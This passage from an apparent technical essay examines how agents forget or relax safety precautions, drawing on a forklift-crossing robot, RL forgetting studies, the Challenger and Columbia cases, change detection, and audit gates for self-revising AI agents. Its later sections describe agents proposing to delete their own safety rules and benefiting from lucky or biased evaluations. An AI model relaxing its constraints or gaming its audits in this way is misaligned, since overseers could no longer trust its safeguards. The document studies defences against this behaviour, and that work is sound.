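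$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000}\approx e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61$$

So the robot estimates the risk as zero about 61% of the time. The rest of the time, its window contains at least one event, and its estimate is at least 1 in 5,000, twice the true rate. The estimate is correct only when averaged over many windows.

If the robot stops only when its window contains an event, 61% of the dangerous forklifts will arrive while it isn't stopping. A robot that counts only collisions does worse. After each collision it stops for 5,000 crossings, during which it can't have another. Its window is then empty, so it drives through without stopping until the next collision, which takes another 10,000 crossings on average. It has one collision every 15,000 crossings, compared with one every 10,000 if it never stopped.

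A longer window reduces these errors, but the robot then takes longer to respond when the hazard really has gone:

| Window, in crossings | Approximate time covered | Collisions if the robot logs near misses (never stopping = 100%) | Collisions if it counts only collisions | Further stops after the last event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 year | 61% | 67% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 37% | 50% | 10,000 |
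| 20,000 | 4 years | 14% | 33% | 20,000 |
| 50,000 | 10 years | 0.7% | 17% | 50,000 |

With the longest window, a robot that logs near misses avoids nearly every collision, but it may keep stopping for ten years after the company scraps its forklifts. It also detects growing danger slowly. If dangerous forklifts became ten times as common, the true risk would be 10 in 10,000. After 1,000 more crossings, the robot with the 5,000-crossing window would on average estimate the risk at 2.8 in 10,000, and the robot with the 50,000-crossing window would estimate it at 1.2 in 10,000.

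The right window length depends on how rare the hazard is. If a hazard strikes on 5% of crossings, a window of only 100 crossings would include no hazard events less than 1% of the time. But the robot uses the window to estimate how common the hazard is, so it can't choose the right length from its own data alone. A language-model agent whose memory fills up with harmless tasks faces a similar difficulty.

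### Overwriting what the agent has learned

The robot that kept to its detour stored a separate number for each route, so its low estimate for the direct route never changed. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared parameters, so training on one route can change the estimate for another.

A small example shows how this can erase a precaution. Suppose the robot values a route by adding three numbers: one for driving straight ahead, one for well-lit aisles and one for this particular crossing. They begin at 5, 5 and 0, so the direct route is worth 10. The detour is worth 6, as before. The collision lowers the direct route's total to −1, and the learning rule spreads that fall of 11 equally over the three numbers. The robot now takes the detour. On other deliveries, it drives straight down well-lit aisles safely and earns 10 each time, which brings the first two numbers back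 up to a total of 10. The number for the crossing is still about −3.7, so the direct route is now worth 6.3, more than the detour. The robot goes back to the crossing although it has had no new experience there and the forklifts are still running.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found the same cycle in deep Q-networks. These agents estimate the value of each action with a neural network trained on a buffer of recent experience. A successful agent has few accidents, so the old ones eventually drop out of the buffer, and the network's estimates for the actions that led to them can then drift back up. A large penalty for accidents doesn't prevent this, because the penalty drops out with them. Neither does keeping all past experience, because accidents become a vanishing share of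 the training data.

A simple demonstration is a game called Adventure Seeker. An agent on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The correct policy is to climb when below a certain height and step back when above it. The agent soon learned to avoid the edge. With further training, it began to move uphill wherever it was, and fell off again.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability $F(s')$ that the next state $s'$ will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The agent then trains its value estimates toward

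$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the fear. The fear network has its own store of the states that came just before past catastrophes, and these always make up half of its training examples, however long ago they occurred. With intrinsic fear, every agent stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. Results on Atari video games were mixed: the agents lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but about as many as before in Seaquest, where they scored higher. Lipton and colleagues also tried simply replaying catastrophes more often to the original network on the toy problems, and it did no better than the ordinary agent.

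The algorithm never removes a state from the danger store, so a robot could keep fearing the crossing after the forklifts are gone. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear network, intrinsic fear lowers the agent's average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the best policy enters a danger zone. This bound is small while the danger is real, because the best policy then stays away. Once the danger has gone, the best policy may go through the old danger zone, which makes the bound much larger.

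Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested directly whether continued learning was the cause. They used the video game Pong and declared it a catastrophe if the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. For about four hours, a person watched the game and blocked every such move. A classifier trained on that person's decisions then took over. Each blocked move also earned the agent a penalty. The agent learned to play well but kept attempting forbidden moves, so the researchers varied two conditions, whether the agent chose its actions partly at random and whether it was still learning:

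| How the agent chose actions | Still learning: attempted catastrophes per game | Learning rate set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the highest-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Stopping the agent's learning helped, but removing the randomness while it was still learning did not. Saunders and colleagues also examined an agent that had mastered the game and found that its probability of making a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. They concluded that the agent was forgetting the danger and had to rediscover it.

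Setting the learning rate to zero doesn't work in a changing environment, because the agent can't adapt. Saunders and colleagues instead left the classifier in place permanently, so that the precaution did not depend on the agent's memory. It stopped every catastrophe in Pong. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, it reduced deaths about fiftyfold but did not eliminate them. An early version failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a part of the screen where the classifier did not recognise the danger. Such a classifier is also harder to train when the agent is already careful. Saunders and colleagues estimated that, even for Pong, a person watching an agent that rarely attempted the forbidden move would have needed 110 days to collect enough examples.

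### Current methods

Coursey and colleagues define the problem so that an agent must respect old limits whenever old conditions return, and they tested how well current methods do this. Two of their benchmarks use simulated running robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The robots lose legs and get them back every million steps, and they must never exceed a fixed speed. In the third benchmark, a robotic arm must close a faucet, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping a coffee mug, then repeat the three tasks. The safety constraint stays the same throughout each benchmark.

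They compared eight methods, six of which appear below. PPO is a standard learning algorithm with no protection for safety or memory. CPO and CPPO-PID limit safety costs. PPO+EWC adds elastic weight consolidation to protect old settings. Safe EWC also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. CF-EWC omits this penalty and instead gives less protection to settings associated with unsafe behavior. Forgetting is the drop in reward when the agent returns to an earlier task, as a fraction of the range of rewards.

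| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: safety cost | Arm: tasks completed | Arm: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 126,259 |

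Safe EWC did best overall on the cheetah and had the lowest safety cost on the ant. On the arm, a harder case, CPO's safety violations jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues take this as a sign that CPO forgets the constraint when the reward changes. The second jump is better evidence, since the first might only show that the arm had not yet learned to reach the button safely.

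Safe EWC had no such jumps, but it completed only 14% of the tasks, against 85% for CPO. An arm that rarely reaches the button has fewer chances to tip the mug, so the low cost does not prove that Safe EWC retained the constraint better. The arm results also varied widely across the five training runs, and the forgetting score measures reward or task success, not safety.

Letting a network forget its unsafe behavior is not enough, because CF-EWC's safety costs stayed about as high as PPO's. Coursey and colleagues conclude that future methods should explicitly retain the safety constraints. When they moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to another part of the training objective, the cheetah's safety cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak there. But the results match those of PPO+EWC, which has no safety penalty, to the last reported digit, so the penalty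 probably had no effect.

### Normalization of deviance

People also relax precautions after a run of good results. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA engineers and managers came to accept damage they had at first regarded as a departure from the design. She calls this process the normalization of deviance. Her main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after the seals in a booster joint failed.

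The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets did not expect hot gas to reach either of the two O-rings in a joint. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that as the damage recurred, NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, raised the amount they considered acceptable. In March 1984 they approved a flight, reasoning that erosion would not exceed 0.090 inches and that a test joint had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. On a flight in April 1985, an O-ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, and the shuttle kept flying. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, because each safe flight became a reason to lower the standard.

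Vaughan disagrees with that comparison. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she writes in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She says the engineers had analyzed the damage, and later flights convinced them that their analysis was right. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so they believed they had fixed the problem. Similarly, the robot with the short window takes each quiet stretch as evidence that the hazard has gone. A safe return could also hide how close a joint had come to failing. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, the second O-ring held the gas each time.

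The comparison with the robot also fails in other ways. The robot's accident log was empty, while NASA had damaged seals to examine. No one's knowledge had been overwritten either. Vaughan points out that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history. They disagreed with later critics about what it meant. A longer memory would not have changed their interpretation, or the fact that the reviewers who might have objected relied on the project's own engineers for information and that launch schedules and budgets discouraged a long investigation of a fault the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

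NASA's uneventful flights also provided evidence of danger, which its managers missed. On the night before the Challenger launch, they looked for a link between cold weather and O-ring damage, but compared only the flights that had damage, and saw no pattern. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. Although the undamaged flights were poor evidence that the joints were safe in general, they were good evidence of which conditions made them dangerous.

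NASA's experience after the Challenger accident is closer to that of the robot at the crossing. NASA enlarged its safety staff, and the shuttle flew for years without another disaster. Vaughan reports that these successful missions revived the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle, which helped to justify cutting the safety staff again. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating damage from falling foam as a maintenance problem. Vaughan warns against attributing this to forgetting. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget while demanding more of the agency, and that pressure would have remained however well NASA's staff remembered Challenger.

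## How much evidence is enough to relax a constraint

A run of good results like NASA's can justify relaxing a constraint if it is long enough. How long it must be depends on what the constraint costs and what the harm would cost. Let $B$ be the benefit of ignoring the constraint on one occasion, $C$ the cost of the harm it guards against, and $p$ the extra probability of that harm if the agent ignores it. On average, relaxing the constraint gains $B$ and loses $pC$, so the agent should relax it only if

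$$p\,C<B,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<\frac{B}{C}$$

Suppose a busier robot uses the crossing 200 times a day, around the clock. Each stop costs 0.05 euros in lost time and a collision costs 50,000 euros, so skipping the stop saves money only if the risk of a collision is below one in a million per crossing. Suppose also that while forklifts use the route, one crossing in 1,000 without a stop ends in a collision. A day without stopping would then save 10 euros and cause 10,000 euros of damage on average, so the robot has to be very sure that the forklifts have gone.

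The probability $p$ must include the robot's own uncertainty. If the robot assigns a 10% chance to the crossing carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a 90% chance to it carrying none, then $p$ is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high. The rule also requires a numerical value, $C$, for every harm. If a collision could kill someone, the people responsible may set $C$ far higher or forbid the relaxation whatever the evidence.

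### Counting uneventful crossings

The most direct evidence comes from driving through many times without stopping and counting the collisions. If the risk per crossing is $p$, the chance of $n$ crossings without a collision is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. So after $n$ crossings without a collision, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

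To lower the limit to one in a million, the robot needs 3 million uneventful crossings without a stop. At 200 a day, that takes 41 years. A single collision during the trial would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million crossings, or 65 years. If the forklifts are still running, the first collision will come after five days on average. The warehouse is also very unlikely to stay the same for 41 years, so the early crossings would soon be evidence about conditions that no longer exist.

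A less demanding standard of proof doesn't help much. The decision rule needs only an average estimate of the risk, not a 95% limit. If the robot initially treats every level of risk as equally likely, its average estimate after $n$ uneventful crossings is $1/(n+2)$. That falls below one in a million after a million crossings, which still takes 14 years.

Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events does not prove a drug harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. But *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can also make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. After 3,000 uneventful crossings, the rule puts the upper limit on the robot's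 risk at 1 in 1,000, even if the company has scrapped every forklift. A manager who mistook that limit for an estimate of the risk would keep the stop for decades.

### Looking for the hazard itself

A camera above the crossing can provide much better evidence, because it records whether forklifts still come. Let $q$ be the probability that forklifts still use the route. If they do, the risk per crossing is 1 in 1,000, and if they don't, assume for now that it is zero. The overall risk is then $q/1{,}000$, so the robot may cross without stopping once $q$ is below 1 in 1,000, which puts the overall risk below 1 in a million.

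Suppose that forklifts, when they use the route, pass at random about twice an hour. The chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is then $e^{-2t}$. If the route has closed, the chance of seeing none is 1. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{in use}\mid\text{none seen in }t\text{ hours})}{P(\text{closed}\mid\text{none seen in }t\text{ hours})}=\frac{P(\text{in use})}{P(\text{closed})}\times e^{-2t}$$

If the starting odds are even, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the result falls below 1 in 1,000 after about 3.5 hours. The robot can keep stopping during this time, so gathering the evidence doesn't reduce safety.

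The camera needs only 3.5 hours instead of 41 years because forklifts pass every half hour on an active route, while even a robot that never stops would have a collision only every five days. But to use the camera, the robot must already know how often forklifts pass and that they are what makes the crossing dangerous, which isn't necessary for counting collisions.

If a collision were ten times as bad, the robot that counts crossings would need about 410 years, while the one with the camera would need only 1.2 more hours. A more pessimistic starting point also makes little difference to the robot with the camera, which needs 5.4 hours if it begins 98% sure that forklifts still use the route.

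The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions about when forklifts should appear are correct. If forklifts don't run at weekends and the robot watches on a Sunday, it will see none whether the route is open or closed. It will then calculate that the crossing is safe, even though there is still an even chance that the route is open and the risk of crossing on Monday is 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the limit.

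The robot can't rule out an unannounced pause by watching on a single day. Suppose the forklifts stand idle on 1% of days because of a breakdown or a holiday the robot doesn't know about. However long it watches that day, it can't get $q$ much below 1%, which leaves the risk ten times too high. Watching for 3.5 hours on each of two days would be enough if a pause on one day didn't make a pause on the other more likely, which excludes a Saturday and the following Sunday. A broken camera would also show no forklifts moving, so the robot should check that its camera still registers other things, such as passing workers.

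A wrong arrival rate causes a similar problem. If forklifts pass only once every two hours, the chance of seeing none in 3.5 hours is 17%, and $q$ is still about 15%. Even if the collision risk falls in proportion to the traffic, to 1 in 4,000, the overall risk is 37 times the limit. A robot that assigns a 10% chance to such light traffic would need to watch for 6.4 hours, mostly to rule out that possibility.

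The crossing may have other hazards. If there is a 1% chance that automatic carts now cross there and are as dangerous as the forklifts were, the risk is ten times the limit, and no amount of watching for forklifts will lower it. The camera therefore has to record everything that could hit the robot.

Finally, the evidence becomes less reliable over time. In the earlier example, a closed route has a 1% chance of reopening each week, so the chance that forklifts are back exceeds 1 in 1,000 within a day of the last observation. A robot that relies on such evidence has to keep checking the route.

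### Detecting change in a stream of observations

Statisticians call the task of finding out quickly when a stream of observations has begun to follow a different pattern change detection. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey the main methods. The best known, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running score $W$. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability of an observation $x$ under the old conditions and $f_1(x)$ its probability under the new ones. After the $n$-th observation, the score becomes

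$$W_n=\max\left(0,\;W_{n-1}+\log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right)$$

The score rises when an observation fits the new conditions better than the old ones and falls when it fits the old ones better, but it never drops below zero. The method raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $b$.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with simulated measurements whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 after the 500th, a shift too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 measurements after it occurred. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

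At the crossing, the old condition is two forklifts an hour and the new one is none. Every quiet hour adds 2 to the score, and every forklift sets it back to zero, because a forklift is impossible if the route has closed. The method therefore amounts to waiting for a long enough gap since the last forklift. The table gives the cost of the stops the robot makes during that gap, and the average time until a false alarm if forklifts keep running day and night:

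| Quiet period required | Cost of stopping meanwhile | Average time until a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.83 euros | 27 hours |
| 3.5 hours | 1.46 euros | 23 days |
| 5 hours | 2.08 euros | 1.3 years |
| 7 hours | 2.92 euros | 69 years |

A robot that watches continuously needs a longer quiet period than the 3.5 hours that was enough for a single watch, because each passing forklift starts a new gap and eventually one will be long by chance. Doubling the quiet period to 7 hours makes false alarms about a thousand times rarer.

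This favorable exchange holds more generally. Xie and colleagues give a formula for the shortest achievable delay when false alarms are rare:

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{|\log\alpha|}{D(f_1\|f_0)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms, and $D(f_1\|f_0)$ is the average amount that each observation adds to the score after the change. CUSUM achieves this delay. Because of the logarithm, designers can make false alarms much rarer for a modest extra wait, as long as each observation separates the two conditions well. At the crossing, camera footage separates them well but collision counts do not, so the delay with collision counts is long wherever the designers set the threshold.

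When the robot is deciding whether to drop the stop, wrongly concluding that the forklifts have gone is dangerous, while being slow to notice that they have gone only wastes time. Once it has dropped the stop, the danger is in being slow to notice that the forklifts have returned, and a false alarm only wastes time. Designers should therefore require more evidence to relax a constraint than to tighten it. At this crossing, seeing one forklift is enough to justify stopping again, although the first to return may be the one that hits the robot.

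*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that, unlike CUSUM, requires an assumption about how often changes happen. The method tracks the probability of every possible "run length", the time since conditions last changed. With each new observation, the run length either grows by one step or, if a change has occurred, drops to zero. The algorithm weighs these possibilities by how often changes are assumed to happen and by how well the data since each possible change predict the new observation. Adams and MacKay call the chance of a change at each step the "hazard function", a statistical term that doesn't refer to danger.

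One example uses the dates of British coal mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962. The model assumes that explosions happen at a steady average rate until an abrupt change, and that the rate after a change is independent of the rate before it. Under these assumptions, a robot that detects a change should discard its old risk estimate and start again from its initial assumptions. It should not treat the change as evidence that the risk has fallen, since the risk may have risen, for example because traffic has become heavier.

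At the earlier closure rate of 2% a week, the same kind of reasoning gives a quiet period of 8.3 hours. The robot needs more than 3.5 hours because it no longer starts from even odds. It has just seen a forklift, so it knows the route was open then, and routes seldom close on any particular day. If the closure rate is 0.5% a week, the quiet period rises only to 9.0 hours. The assumed closure rate therefore hardly matters for a robot with a camera, although it determined almost the whole result for a robot that avoided the crossing and saw nothing. The robot must count only hours when forklifts would normally run, or it will mistake an ordinary night for a closure.

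### Testing one proposal after another

Anyone who tests repeatedly faces the robot's problem with gaps. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* considers a trial of two equally good treatments in which researchers test for a difference at the 5% level as results accumulate. One test gives a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. If the researchers test five times and stop at the first positive result, the chance is 14%. It rises to 19% with ten tests and 37% with a hundred, and it approaches 100% if they keep testing indefinitely. According to *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024), many classical tests control errors only at a fixed sample size because they come from fields such as agriculture, where all the results of an experiment arrived together.

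Software agents that revise themselves make this problem worse, because they test new proposals as well as new data. Suppose an agent proposes 20 relaxations, none of them safe, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the test. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. *PACE* (2026) describes the usual practice as keeping any revision that scores higher than the current version on a small set of test tasks. Some revisions score higher by luck, so the agent keeps changing itself even when no real improvement is available. A larger test set only delays the problem, because the number of comparisons keeps growing.

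Fresh data answer part of this. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026), Wei, Guan and colleagues study agents that revise their own prompts, memory and code, and give a rule for admitting revisions. Suppose that in each of $T$ rounds the agent proposes at most $K$ candidates, and the evaluator then draws $m$ new tasks that played no part in producing them. If each task's loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate in every round satisfies

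$$\text{true change in loss}\;\le\;\text{measured change}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(KT/\delta)}{m}}$$

The evaluator accepts a candidate only if the right-hand side is negative. With five candidates in each of 20 rounds, 1,000 fresh tasks per round and a 5% error allowance, a candidate must reduce the measured loss by more than 0.12. With 10,000 tasks per round, the threshold falls to 0.04. Wei and colleagues stress that keeping the test tasks secret doesn't make them fresh. If an agent uses the result of one test to design its next proposal, the old tasks have influenced that proposal and can no longer test it fairly.

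Confidence sequences deal with repeated looks at accumulating data. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $\mathrm{CI}_1,\mathrm{CI}_2,\dots$, one for each sample size, with

$$P\big(\theta\in\mathrm{CI}_t\ \text{for every }t\ge 1\big)\;\ge\;1-\alpha$$

where $\theta$ is the true value. The experimenter may look after every observation and stop for any reason. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct sequences whose intervals are less than twice as wide as the ordinary ones. Since halving an interval's width takes about four times as much data, a team that wants to check its results continuously may need up to four times as many observations.

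Designers can also divide a single error budget among many proposals. *SGM* (2025) assigns each proposal its share before testing begins, so that the probability of ever accepting a harmful change stays within the total. The guarantee no longer holds if the scoring or the conditions change outside this process. The accepted change may also alter the conditions itself. For example, forklift drivers may behave differently once the robot no longer stops. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a test that widens its margin to allow for the shift a change causes, and that keeps the current version when the result is inconclusive.

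These precautions do not always improve an agent's performance. *TAME* (2026) cites work by Hu and Tang in which statistical tests of updates led to no better final scores over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher. If a bad update only lowers a score, a later update can make up the loss. But mistakenly relaxing a safety constraint can do permanent harm before a later update corrects the mistake, so final scores are a poor reason to give up the tests for safety constraints.

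All these guarantees assume that the test data represent the conditions the agent will face. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods for approving a series of updates to medical software can control errors only if the data distribution stays the same.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to test a policy under changing conditions. The algorithm estimates how a new policy would have performed in each past episode, fits a trend to those estimates and projects it forward, then does the same for the existing safe policy. It adopts the new policy only if the lower end of the new policy's projected range is above the upper end of the safe policy's. It uses one part of the data to find the candidate and another to test it, although successive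 tests reuse some data.

Chandak and colleagues compared the trend-based algorithm with a similar one that assumed stable conditions. Both were supposed to do worse than the safe policy at most 5% of the time. In a simulated recommender system where users' interests changed with the seasons, the algorithm that assumed stability failed 19.8% of the time under slow change and 11.9% under the fastest. It failed less often under fast change because the data varied so much that it seldom reached the statistical confidence it needed to update at all. The trend-based algorithm failed between 4.7% and 6.6% of the time.

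However, the method does not suit the crossing. It assumes that performance changes smoothly, but a forklift route can close overnight. The earlier policy must also sometimes have taken each action the new one might take, so a robot that always stopped would have no usable data. Chandak and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

### Evidence-Governed Evolution

An evidence gate is a test, fixed in advance, that a proposed relaxation must pass before it takes effect. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) combines many of these statistical precautions in a gate called Evidence-Governed Evolution. It applies to any lasting change an agent proposes to itself, such as a new prompt or a new rule for using tools. The gate would apply, for example, if a language-model agent directing the warehouse robots proposed to delete the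 instruction to stop at the crossing.

The agent may develop its proposal however it likes, but it must freeze the proposal before the audit. An auditor outside the agent's control then draws fresh tasks and runs both the frozen proposal and a comparison version on them. If the agent uses the audit results to improve the proposal, the improved version counts as a new proposal and must be tested on new tasks.

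To pass, the candidate must beat the current version by a set margin on at least one primary objective, such as deliveries per hour. It must also be "non-inferior" to a fixed reference version on every protected capability, such as noticing obstacles, meaning that it is worse by no more than a set tolerance. Whoever is responsible for the system must fix these margins before the audit. No score can compensate for breaking certain requirements, such as limits on the agent's permissions.

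The auditor's scoring may itself be wrong. A language model that grades the agent's work might prefer the candidate's confident style, for instance. Lonkar therefore has the auditor calibrate the everyday evaluator against a more trustworthy reference procedure, such as an automatic check or a panel of people, on a separate sample of tasks. Let $\bar d$ be the candidate's average advantage over $n$ audit tasks as the everyday evaluator scores it, and $\bar w$ the average amount by which that evaluator overstates the advantage on $m$ calibration tasks. With scores between 0 and 1, the auditor computes a cautious estimate of the true advantage:

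$$L=\left(\bar d-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}}\right)-\left(\bar w+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/e)}{m}}\right)$$

The first bracket allows for luck in the audit, and the second subtracts the most that the evaluator's bias is likely to have added. The candidate passes a primary test if $L$ is at least the required improvement, and a protected test if $L$ is no lower than minus the tolerance. The error allowance $e$ shrinks with every test, so the chance of ever accepting a candidate that should have failed stays below a fixed limit. A passing candidate first runs as a "canary", with limited traffic and permissions, under stopping rules fixed beforehand. Lonkar notes that restoring the old version can't undo what the agent has already done.

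The fixed reference version guards against slow decline. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied a decline called bio-creep, in which each new version is only slightly worse than the last and so passes a non-inferiority test. In one simulation, each new diagnostic model lost 2.5 percentage points on one of two accuracy measures and gained 1.25 on the other, with the measures alternating. When the policy compared each model only with the latest approved one, both measures ended up well below where they had started. Policies that compared each model with all earlier approved versions controlled the decline.

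A reference version also goes out of date eventually. Lonkar allows a new one only after a "bridge test", which compares it with the old reference on fresh data and has its own tolerance. The total decline from the first reference is then at most the sum of the bridge tolerances and the current candidate's tolerance. If three replacements may each lose one point and the candidate two, the total loss is at most five. This limit holds only if the kind of task stays the same. After a real change in the environment, the old and new scores measure different things, so adding the losses no longer gives a meaningful total.

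Lonkar has not tested the method on a real agent. The evidence is a computer simulation of 3,000 campaigns for each setting, with ten candidates in each campaign. About half the candidates improved the primary score by 0.25 and the rest lowered it by 0.10, while the gate required an improvement of at least 0.05. Lonkar varied how much the everyday evaluator overrated the candidates, and compared the full gate with one that skipped calibration:

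| Overrating by the evaluator | Campaigns that accepted a harmful update, without calibration | The same, with calibration | Good updates accepted with calibration, 5,000 tasks per sample | The same, 20,000 tasks per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 | 65.7% | 100% |

The uncalibrated gate's results follow almost directly from the chosen numbers. A harmful update overrated by 0.10 appears to make no difference and fails, while one overrated by 0.25 appears to gain 0.15 and passes. The more informative result is that calibration also leads the gate to reject good updates. With 5,000 tasks per sample, the full gate rejected between a quarter and a half of them, while the gate without calibration accepted them all.

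In another test, Lonkar gave the gate misleading calibration data that put the overrating at 0.05 when it was 0.25. The gate then accepted a harmful update in every campaign. Calibrating on last year's tasks after the environment has changed could cause the same failure.

The gate also needs a lot of data. In Lonkar's planning example, which aims to detect a true effect 0.10 above the required level, the first candidate needs about 85,000 tasks for each measure, and the hundredth needs about 232,000. An agent that proposes many changes would soon use up most supplies of fresh tasks, especially if people have to check the calibration sample.

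Average scores are the wrong measure for rare accidents. If deleting the stop raised the collision rate from zero to 1 in 1,000, a score that counted each collision as a failure would fall by only 0.001. The simulation's tolerance for protected capabilities was 0.20, so this relaxation could easily pass even though its risk is a thousand times the robot's limit. Tightening the tolerance to one in a million would be impractical because Lonkar's formula would then require more than ten trillion crossings. Lonkar acknowledges that averages can hide rare catastrophes and recommends separate hard constraints or limits on how often particular events may happen. Before considering delivery scores for the crossing, the auditor could require camera evidence that the forklifts have gone.

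## Permissions that expire unless they are renewed

In the camera example, evidence that the forklifts had gone was reliable for less than a day, because a closed route may reopen. Permission to cross without stopping should expire when that evidence is too old to rely on. Some methods from control engineering and machine learning forbid anything not yet shown to be safe and give each demonstration of safety less weight as it ages, so an agent that stops testing a permission eventually loses it.

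### SafeOpt

These methods grew out of SafeOpt, an algorithm whose permissions never expire. It searches for the best setting of a system while trying only settings that there is good reason to think are safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015) and applied it to movie recommendation and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig extended it to systems with several safety constraints in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) and used it to tune the flight controller of a small drone.

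Suppose the warehouse robot uses SafeOpt to choose its speed in an aisle that ends at a shelf. On each run it brakes in front of the shelf and measures its margin $g(a)$, the number of meters to spare at speed $a$. A negative margin means it hits the shelf. SafeOpt has to start with at least one speed known to be safe, say 0.5 meters per second.

A Gaussian process estimates the margin at speeds the robot hasn't tried. This is a statistical model that gives each speed a best estimate $\mu(a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(a)$, which is small near the tested speeds and grows with distance from them. After $n-1$ tests, SafeOpt computes a confidence interval for every speed:

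$$Q_n(a)=\Big[\mu_{n-1}(a)-\sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_{n-1}(a),\;\;\mu_{n-1}(a)+\sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_{n-1}(a)\Big]$$

The number $\beta_n$ sets how cautious the interval is. Permission depends on the lower confidence bound $l_n(a)$, the most pessimistic margin that the data allow. SafeOpt also assumes that the margin changes by at most $L$ for each unit of speed. It then admits a new speed $a'$ to the safe set if some speed $a$ already in the set satisfies

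$$l_n(a)-L\,|a-a'|\;\ge\;0$$

If the lower bound on the margin at 0.5 m/s is 0.9 m, and each extra 0.1 m/s can reduce the margin by at most 0.3 m, the robot may drive at up to 0.8 m/s. A test at that speed might give a lower bound of 0.6 m, which raises the limit to 1.0 m/s. If a test there gives 0.15 m, the limit rises to 1.05 m/s. The set of permitted speeds grows from those the robot has already shown to be safe, in smaller steps as it nears the real limit.

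Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every test in the sequence is safe if the assumptions about the margin hold. The robot can therefore relax a speed limit without waiting for an accident to find out which speeds are unsafe. It also learns much faster than a robot that counts collisions, because it measures how close it came to a collision on every run without one.

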